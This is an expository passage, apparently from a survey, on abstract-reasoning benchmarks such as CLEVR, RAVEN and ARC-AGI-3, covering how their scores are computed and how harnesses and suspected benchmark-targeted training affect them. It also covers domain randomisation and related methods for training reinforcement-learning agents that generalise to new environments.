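The designs of the early tests of these mechanisms are still useful, although the tests themselves are now mainly of historical interest. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced *CLEVR* because models could often answer questions about photographs by exploiting biases in the data. A program places simple solids in a scene and generates questions about them, such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow cylinder. The dataset has 100,000 images and 864,968 questions, according to *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022). Each question comes with the steps needed to answer it. For example, the steps for counting the objects left of the red one are to find the red object, select everything to its left and count.

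The best earlier model scored 68.5 per cent, or 76.6 after Santoro and colleagues retuned it. Their relation network scored 95.5 per cent, above the human figure of 92.6. The difference was greatest on questions that compare an attribute of two objects. The relation network scored 97.1 per cent on these questions, while the earlier model scored 52.3, about the same as guessing from the type of question.

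Those scores come from test scenes of the same kind as the training scenes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) describes a version of CLEVR in which the test scenes differ from the training scenes. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swap colours. A model that has tied "cube" to certain colours will fail, even though it saw every shape and every colour in training.

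Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) went further in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. Their Procedurally Generated Matrices follow Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver picks the missing picture from eight choices, so random guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time. Every rule governing the pictures combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, shapes may get darker along each row.

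The dataset divides its puzzles into training and test sets in eight ways. In the interpolation split, the training puzzles use every other value on the colour and size scales, and the test puzzles use the values in between. In the extrapolation split, the training puzzles use the lower half of each scale and the test puzzles use the upper half. For five of the splits, the table gives the accuracy of the researchers' best model, which used a relation network to score each choice.

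| Split | New puzzles like those in training, % | Test puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (no systematic difference) | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| New pairs of familiar rules | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Rules about the colour of shapes, absent from training | 59.1 | 12.5 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. The model did moderately well on values between those seen in training and on new pairs of rules, but scored close to chance on values beyond the training range. It scored exactly at chance on the colour of shapes, although it had trained on rules about the colour of lines. In that split, the colour of shapes had never mattered during training, so training would have rewarded the model for ignoring it.

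Barrett and colleagues also trained the model to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle. Accuracy on new pairs of rules rose from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent, but accuracy on extrapolation fell slightly, from 17.2 to 15.5 per cent. They suggest that the model may have failed to recognise values outside its training range, since the extrapolation and interpolation splits use the same rules. If so, the low score is weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

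A network can also beat chance on a multiple-choice test without seeing the puzzle. Barrett and colleagues trained one network on the eight choices alone, and it scored 22.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 for guessing. A plain convolutional network that received the whole puzzle scored only 33.0 per cent, so much of its lead over chance may have come from the choices.

RAVEN, a 2019 set of similar puzzles, had a more serious flaw of this kind. Its designers made each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the answer is a large black triangle, the wrong choices might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the choices are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a model can find the answer without looking at the puzzle by combining the most common size, colour and shape.

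I-RAVEN, a corrected version of RAVEN, balances the answer choices so that none stands out. For example, two sizes, two colours and two shapes give eight combinations, and each can appear once. I-RAVEN-X extends the original's three-picture rows and small ranges of values, so a solver has to apply rules to longer rows and wider ranges. It also adds uncertainty about what each picture contains.

### From choosing an answer to constructing one

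The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, introduced by François Chollet in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1, gives the solver no answers to choose from. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid, with every cell correct. Each task has its own rule, which relies on basic ideas such as objects, containment and counting. The solver works from a fixed set of examples and does not act in an environment, whereas the later ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive puzzles.

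The winning entry in the annual ARC Prize competition scored 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 at its high-effort setting scored 88 per cent on a different set of test tasks. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but more steps per task and rules that depend on context. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two people without special training solved each task. But the average person scores about 60 per cent, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

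| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score, % |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the ARC Prize competition | 24.0 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 |

The rows are not all comparable. The competition used a fully private test set and limited computation to about 20 cents per task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 per task. The last figure comes from OpenAI's own table. Still, these differences are too small to explain the overall change. Vahdati and colleagues had concluded from the sharp drop in scores between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that AI systems have fundamental limits in combining rules. Scores above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 make that conclusion hard to defend for the leading models.

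It is less clear how new the tasks are to these models. ARC presents grids to language models as numbers from 0 to 9. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as in ARC's colour scheme, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They infer that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. The private tasks are unpublished, so the model could not have recalled their answers, but training on many similar public tasks may have taught it which rules to expect. Chollet and colleagues believe this helps models but say they cannot measure by how much.

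### Does the right answer rest on the right relation?

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Models had to produce the output grid and state the rule behind it. The researchers judged whether each rule expressed the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

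In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent numbers and took the second smallest. This happened to produce the right grid, so a tester who checked only the grid would have counted it as a success.

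The best models often relied on such unintended rules, and their rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. Judging the rules requires some discretion, and a model's stated rule may not be how it reached its answer. However, the grids followed the stated rules in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

The shortcuts depend partly on how the test presents the tasks. Converting the picture to text replaces the colours with arbitrary numbers. This puts green before magenta, an order that isn't in the picture, and some models used it. As in the test with the orange key, a tester could check for this by shuffling the colour numbers and running each task again. The rule "remove the top and bottom objects" would give the same result, but a rule that sorts by colour number could give a different one.

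Giving the models pictures removes the numbers but creates a larger problem. The table shows the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

| | Text | Images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People, who worked from images and drew their answers in an editor, scored 73 per cent. The models' accuracy fell sharply on images, but a substantial share of the rules they stated still captured the intended idea. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could use software to analyse the image. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the relations in text and understated it in images. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may read images much better.

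Giving a model the same problems as images and as exact lists of objects helps to separate perception from reasoning. On CLEVR, Santoro and colleagues' relation network scored 96.4 per cent with lists and 95.5 per cent with images, so perception was not limiting its performance. The same comparison on Barrett and colleagues' extrapolation puzzles could show whether their model failed to perceive the darker and larger shapes or failed to apply the rule to them.

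Testing each rule on more inputs also helps to expose shortcuts, which may work on one grid but fail on the next. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. Of the models they evaluated, all with public weights, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5 per cent of the grids right on average. It did well on finding the centre (83.3 per cent) but badly on counting (33.3 per cent) and on judging whether things are the same or different (36.3 per cent). No model solved all ten grids in more than 24 per cent of tasks.

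If the models solved either all ten grids or none in each task, an average of 63.5 per cent would mean solving all ten in 63.5 per cent of tasks. If every grid were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, they would solve all ten in only about 1 per cent of tasks. The actual result lies between the two, so on many tasks the models solved some grids but not others.

That pattern could come from a shortcut that works only on certain grids, or from a correct rule applied with occasional errors, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. Mondorf and colleagues wrote each task as a program that can produce any number of further grids, so a tester could distinguish the two explanations by generating grids on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A model that relies on the shortcut should fail mostly on those grids, while occasional errors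 should be about as common on the other grids.

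## Testing whether an agent can work out rules and goals by acting

ARC-AGI-2 and similar grid puzzles give the solver examples of the rule before it answers. An agent in an unfamiliar environment usually has to produce its own examples by acting and observing the results. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the earlier ARC tests, released a prominent test of this ability called ARC-AGI-3. It is a collection of small turn-based games.

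The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions are no advantage. At launch, the foundation told language models only that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, not what counted as winning or what any key did. The designers also left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

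The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities that the games require. One of the games, ls20, shows what they involve. The player moves with the arrow keys, one object on the map changes the shape of a key, and the right shape activates the exit door (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

- Exploration means pressing the arrows and walking into objects to find out what they do.
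- Modelling means working out from the results that a certain object changes the key and that the door depends on the key's shape.
- Goal-setting means guessing that the door is worth reaching, since nobody has told the agent so.
- Planning and execution mean finding a route to the object and then to the door before the limited supply of steps runs out, and changing the route if something unexpected happens.

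Later levels add to these rules. The second has items that refill the supply of steps, the third gives the key a colour, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the map. Memorising the route through the first level does not help an agent on the second, but an agent that has learned what the door requires only has to work out the new element.

A single score covers all four abilities, so a low score does not show which one the agent lacked. Testers have to study the recorded games to find out. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays, along with the models' reasoning, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

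### The games and the human testers

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the fully private set for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately out of distribution, sharing few rules with them. This makes the test more demanding than Procgen, whose test levels come from the same generator as its training levels.

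The public games only demonstrate the format. To make this point, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves.

In San Francisco, ten members of the public with no special training tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt, and the designers revised games that too few people could solve. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person solves them all.

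The human baseline is also more demanding than an average over everyone who tried. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it, by how many actions they took, and uses the upper median, which is the third-best result among four or five finishers. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but one would expect an average well below 100 per cent if many testers did not finish.

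### Counting actions

If people need h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 0.25. If it takes 100, it scores 0.01. An agent that fails to complete the level scores zero. The cap limits the effect of lucky shortcuts, such as finishing in 2 actions where people need 20. (By the printed formula the most an agent can earn on a level is 1.15², or about 1.32, although the text of the paper gives the maximum as 115 per cent.)

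This scoring penalises trial and error, but an agent loses points only if it explores more or makes more mistakes than the people who set the baseline. They were also playing for the first time, so the baseline already includes a reasonable amount of exploration. The foundation counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason for an hour or run a thousand lines of code between two moves without losing points.

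The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels. With five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. The first level is a tutorial that an agent may pass by chance, while the last usually requires everything the agent has learned. A cap also prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for later levels the agent never completed. An agent that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent.

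Under these rules, an agent's final percentage can differ from the share of levels it completes. An agent that completes every level of every game but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels of each game and then gets stuck completes only 60 per cent of the levels, yet it scores higher, at 40 per cent.

To save money, the foundation stops official runs when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In the example with 100 actions, it would have stopped the agent at 50. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4 per cent. This is true of the score for that level, but the agent also can't play the later levels, which count for more.

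### From below 1 per cent to 62.7

At launch, none of the four leading models the foundation tested scored above 0.5 per cent on the semi-private set. The table shows some later official results on that set. The last row uses the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface.

| Reported | Model | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
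| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

The first rows are not quite comparable with the rest because ARC Prize changed its prompt. According to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the new prompt explicitly invites models to carry information from one turn to the next. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so part of the rise to 1.5 per cent may come from the prompt. The later increases are much larger, and the foundation had said it would keep the new prompt.

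Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher with a higher reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports its score at the "High" setting because there was no time to test the higher "Max" setting. The model completed five public games that no model had completed before.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds a second result for Astra, 99.9 per cent, with a harness called the Provider Adapter. With this harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Leading models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they had grasped the rules, although ARC Prize had expected agents to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. For such models, the score is closer to a weighted share of completed levels than the formula would suggest.

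Counting actions does not measure the cost of the thinking between them. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

### What the harness keeps between turns

A language model remembers earlier turns only through what the harness includes in each new request. Suppose an agent clicks on a blue square and a wall disappears. It reasons that blue squares may remove walls and plans to click another blue square to test this. If the harness discards this reasoning, the next request will contain the earlier grids and the click, perhaps with a short note, but not the hypothesis or the planned test. The model has to work them out again, and it may reach a different conclusion each time.

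OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 grids would fit, even at one character per cell. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the record of the level's start before an agent finished it.

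OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation, and compaction replaces old messages with a summary when space runs out. With these changes, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

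These figures come from the public set, while the model's 7.8 per cent comes from the harder semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. But Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games with a different harness, so the comparison does not show which model is better.

The two results for Astra differ for similar reasons. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores below are percentages on the semi-private set.

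| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it made a difference of up to 45 points, but Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. A small amount of private reasoning could then hurt by moving useful thoughts out of the reply and into reasoning that the harness deletes. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

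Better memory alone does not explain Astra's score of 99.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, so Astra must also be much better at using what it remembers.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent. That is still an eightfold increase. The 99.9 per cent figure is more relevant to someone choosing a model to use with OpenAI's own memory features, because it describes the system they would run. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result.

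### General settings and tailored software

If a harness can raise a score this much, the foundation needs a rule about which ones to allow. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rules out harnesses that are built to solve it or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's report of his reply to OpenAI. He accepts general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He considers it tolerable for companies to use different settings as long as they report the settings and the cost.

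Retained reasoning passes this test because OpenAI uses it in its ordinary products. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW notes that it relies on documented features any developer can call. These descriptions are compatible because any customer can use the features with OpenAI's models, but a rival cannot use them to run its own model.

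Tailored harnesses are excluded because a person may have solved part of the problem in advance. The foundation worked with outside researchers who built harnesses around three public games, and then tested these harnesses on all the public games. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search and process the record of its past actions. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On BP35, it scored 0 per cent either way.

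The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that gains from engineered harnesses on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But TR87 is not among the three games the paper names as the researchers' targets, so the two results do not clearly compare a familiar game with an unfamiliar one. They do show that the same harness can make a very large difference in one game and none in another, which is a good reason not to judge it by a few games. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to win, so its score of zero without the harness had another cause, such as poor memory or strategy.

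Chollet's distinction covers harnesses, but a developer can also tailor the model itself by training it on many similar games. The foundation believes developers tailored models to the earlier ARC tests in this way. It tries to discount such training in its official results, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

### Comparing with a different set of games

One way to look for narrow training is to test the same model on similar games its developer could not have targeted. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where its score was about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8's.

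Two individual games gave similar evidence. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from experience with similar games. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The Decoder adds that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

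Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, disputed how much follows from this. The familiar puzzle may be a poor test of novelty, and a worse result on one unusual game may be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broad but much smaller.

Part of the difference in size could come from the scoring. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to complete each level before it can try the next, and later levels count for more. An agent that always gets stuck after two of five levels scores at most 20 per cent. If a modest improvement gets it past the third level and the same idea solves the rest, its score can rise to 100 per cent. A benchmark with different scoring could show a much smaller gain for the same improvement in skill. Judging how general the gain is would require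 results on many unfamiliar games, including the number of levels each model completed.

The same question applies to Astra, which OpenAI released more than five months after ARC-AGI-3 and presented as the beginning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, just as efficiently. It regards Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and goals and a narrow format. An agent that has learned to play such games well may still be poor at using an unfamiliar company's accounting software.

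### What systematic search achieves

An agent can also complete many levels without understanding them. In 2025, before the full release, the foundation ran a competition on a preview of six games, of which three were private. Rudakov and colleagues entered a program that had no training and no language model. It works as follows:

1. It divides the grid into connected areas of one colour and covers up areas that look like a status bar, so that a changing step counter does not make every grid look new.
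2. In games with clicking, it sorts the areas into five groups by how much they look like buttons, based on size, shape and colour. This leaves a few dozen places to click, at most, in a simple scene, compared with 4,096 cells.
3. It records each distinct grid as a point on a map, and each action as an arrow from one point to the next.
4. It tries an untested action from the most promising group. If none is left at the current point, it takes the shortest known route to a point that still has one.
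5. When it has tried all the promising actions it can reach, it moves on to less promising ones.

Over five runs of eight hours each, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 levels of the private games. Random play completed 6, and a system that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code completed 5. In the official competition, a programming error made the program reset the game repeatedly, so it completed only 12 private levels, compared with a median of 16 in the later runs.

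The program keeps a perfect record of what it has tried, which the language-model agents of the time did badly, but it does not work out what the game is about. Several preview levels therefore required less insight than one might infer from language models' failures. The two highest-ranked entries in the competition also relied on search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists StochasticGoose first, with 18 levels. This entry trained a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves on actions that do nothing.

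This kind of search takes many actions. The time limit allowed up to 96,000 steps for one game. If people complete a level in 50 actions and a search program takes 1,000, the program scores (50/1,000)², or 0.25 per cent, under the current scoring, and the official rules for commercial models would stop it after 250 actions. For the full release, the foundation also specified that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It relaxed this limit for tutorial levels, and random play solves the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

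Rudakov and colleagues note two further limits. Their program fails when there are too many possible states to visit, as in the later levels of ls20. It also assumes that it can see the whole state and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a door opened only half the time, the program could try it once, record that it does not open and never count it as untested again.

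More recent entries combine a language model with code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced the three leading open-source entries in the current Kaggle competition as of 30 June. In the winner, The Duck by Tufa Labs, a fairly small language model plays by writing and running Python. The harness deletes old messages, but data the model has stored in Python variables can remain available. The other two, Reki and forge, use a model that receives pictures of the board and chooses actions directly. Reki also has fixed rules that prioritise button-like shapes, much as the graph search does, and stop it clicking on types of object that never respond.

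Elaborate additions did not reliably help. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its model perform worse, and forge's best run had all its extra components switched off. Its developer also reported that results on the public games were a poor guide to the private ranking. The announcement gives the ranking but no scores, so it is unclear how far apart the entries were. The final results are due on 4 December (ARC Prize, 2026).

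An agent that can write code can search without using up actions in the game. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could execute programs, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It could test a route in simulation and make only the successful moves in the real game. This combines the thoroughness of graph search with a model of the rules. It works only while the simulation is accurate, so Astra wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

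## Training on varied environments

The most direct remedy for an agent that fails in new environments is to train it on more varied ones. A developer who trains a policy from scratch by reinforcement learning can add levels, vary the physics, alter the images, or choose levels by how much the agent can learn from them. Each method assumes something about how future environments will differ, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

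### How many levels are enough

CoinRun is a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The character starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on a practically unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with the deeper of two networks.

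| Number of training levels | Training levels solved, % | New levels solved, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, the agent was almost perfect in training but failed a third of the new levels. Most of the improvement from adding training levels came within the first 4,000. A smaller network trained on unlimited levels reached a success rate of only 90.0 per cent, slightly below the deeper network's rate with 2,000 levels.

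In other games, agents need far more training levels. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only the cells around it and had to remember the rest, it scored 68.1 per cent on new mazes after training on 1,000 levels, and needed 64,000 to reach 97.7 per cent. In the later Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues tried training sets of up to 100,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set acts as a curriculum, in which skills from some levels help the agent with others.

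More levels help only with the features that the generator varies. CoinRun always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so adding levels cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right, as a later experiment with a moved coin showed. Extra levels also do not prepare an agent for different gravity if gravity is the same in all of them.

### Varying the physics

Domain randomisation adds this kind of variety. Developers use it mostly for robots that train in simulation, because a simulator never matches the real machine exactly. It works as follows:

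1. Choose the parameters that may differ in reality, such as friction, mass, motor strength and the delay between a command and the movement.
2. Choose a range for each, usually around a measured value.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and run the simulator with those values.
4. Update the policy to raise its average return over many such episodes.

*Physical AI* writes the objective as

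max_θ E_{ξ∼p}[J(π_θ; ξ)],

where ξ is one set of parameter values, p is the distribution they come from, and J is the expected return of the policy π_θ with those values (*Physical AI* (2026) covers training methods for robots generally). For language-model agents, developers can vary the text that describes a state in much the same way.

Training maximises average reward, so the choice of training range affects how much risk the policy takes. Suppose a robot can walk fast or slowly and cannot tell how slippery the floor is. Walking fast earns a reward of 10 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, where the robot falls. Walking slowly earns 6 on either. If 10 per cent of the training floors are slippery, walking fast earns 9 on average, so the policy learns to walk fast and the robot falls whenever the floor is slippery. If half are slippery, walking fast earns only 5 on average,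 so the policy learns to walk slowly, even on floors with good grip.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, measured this trade-off on a simulated humanoid robot. They trained policies with three sets of parameter ranges, then tested them in a second simulator with the robot's standard parameters. Most of the ranges changed together. As an example, the table shows friction as a multiple of its standard value.

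| Ranges | Friction | Error in forward speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.27 |

The narrow ranges did worst, probably because they did not cover the differences between the two simulators. Sideways and turning speeds hardly depended on the ranges, so the best range width can differ even between movements of one robot. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off in racing, where more randomisation made policies more robust but limited their performance.

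The best way to reduce the conflict is to measure what one can. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Measuring first matters more as the number of parameters grows. If the real robot's values lie in the middle fifth of each of ten ranges, a random draw lands in all ten middle fifths about once in ten million episodes, so the policy almost never practises with anything like the real robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies using recorded data from the real system to concentrate the draws on plausible values, instead of drawing uniformly from each range.

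The randomly drawn values must also be physically possible. Static friction cannot be lower than dynamic friction, because an object at rest resists sliding at least as much as one already moving. The simulator in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) drew the two independently and lowered the dynamic value whenever it was too high. If both ranges are the same, this gives half of the simulated floors exactly equal values. The bicycle's developers instead drew dynamic friction first and then a static value above it. They also found that randomising motor gains brought no clear benefit, while starting the bicycle at random velocities helped it discover stable riding almost at once.

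### Changes the simulator leaves out

No randomisation range helps if the simulator lacks the relevant parameter. Cha and colleagues added springs, which none of the policies had trained with, to the simulated robot's joints and commanded a forward speed of 0.8 metres per second. Of three policies trained with domain randomisation, two collapsed and the third made no progress.

Their own method adds forces to the joints using a small neural network, rather than varying named parameters. The network is given random weights at the start of each episode, and the forces it adds depend on how the robot is moving. Policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 metres per second with the springs. On a real robot with heavier feet, extra batteries and a soft mat to cross, all the domain-randomised policies fell and all of theirs succeeded.

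Cha and colleagues designed the winning method and also chose the ranges for its competitor, domain randomisation. In the spring experiment, the domain-randomised policies were already slower before the springs were added, averaging 0.42 metres per second against 0.83 for the new method. The evidence that domain randomisation is weak is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the new method's advantage.

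A policy with good average performance can also break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which any policy from standard domain randomisation breaks the limit in the real environment, however closely every simulator matches it. The action with the highest reward stays within the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality, where the risk is slightly higher. A developer can allow for this difference by training with a stricter limit than the real one.

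### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow, and very wide ranges can make a task too hard to learn from the start. OpenAI addressed both problems when it trained a humanlike robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe their method, automatic domain randomisation:

1. Start with every parameter fixed at one value, measured on the real robot where possible.
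2. Pick a parameter at random, set it to the lower or upper end of its current range, and draw the others as usual.
3. Run the policy. After enough runs at that end, average the results.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
5. Repeat, while the policy continues to train on the current ranges.

The policy trained entirely in simulation, and by the end of training gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. A standard solving program chose the moves, so the policy only had to turn the faces and the whole cube without dropping it.

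Each policy had ten attempts on the real hand at the same scramble, which needed 43 moves. In these tests, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces.

| Training | Average moves completed | Half the scramble completed, % | Full scramble completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, months at larger scale | 17.8 | 30 | 10 |
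| The same, with the widest ranges | 26.8 | 60 | 20 |

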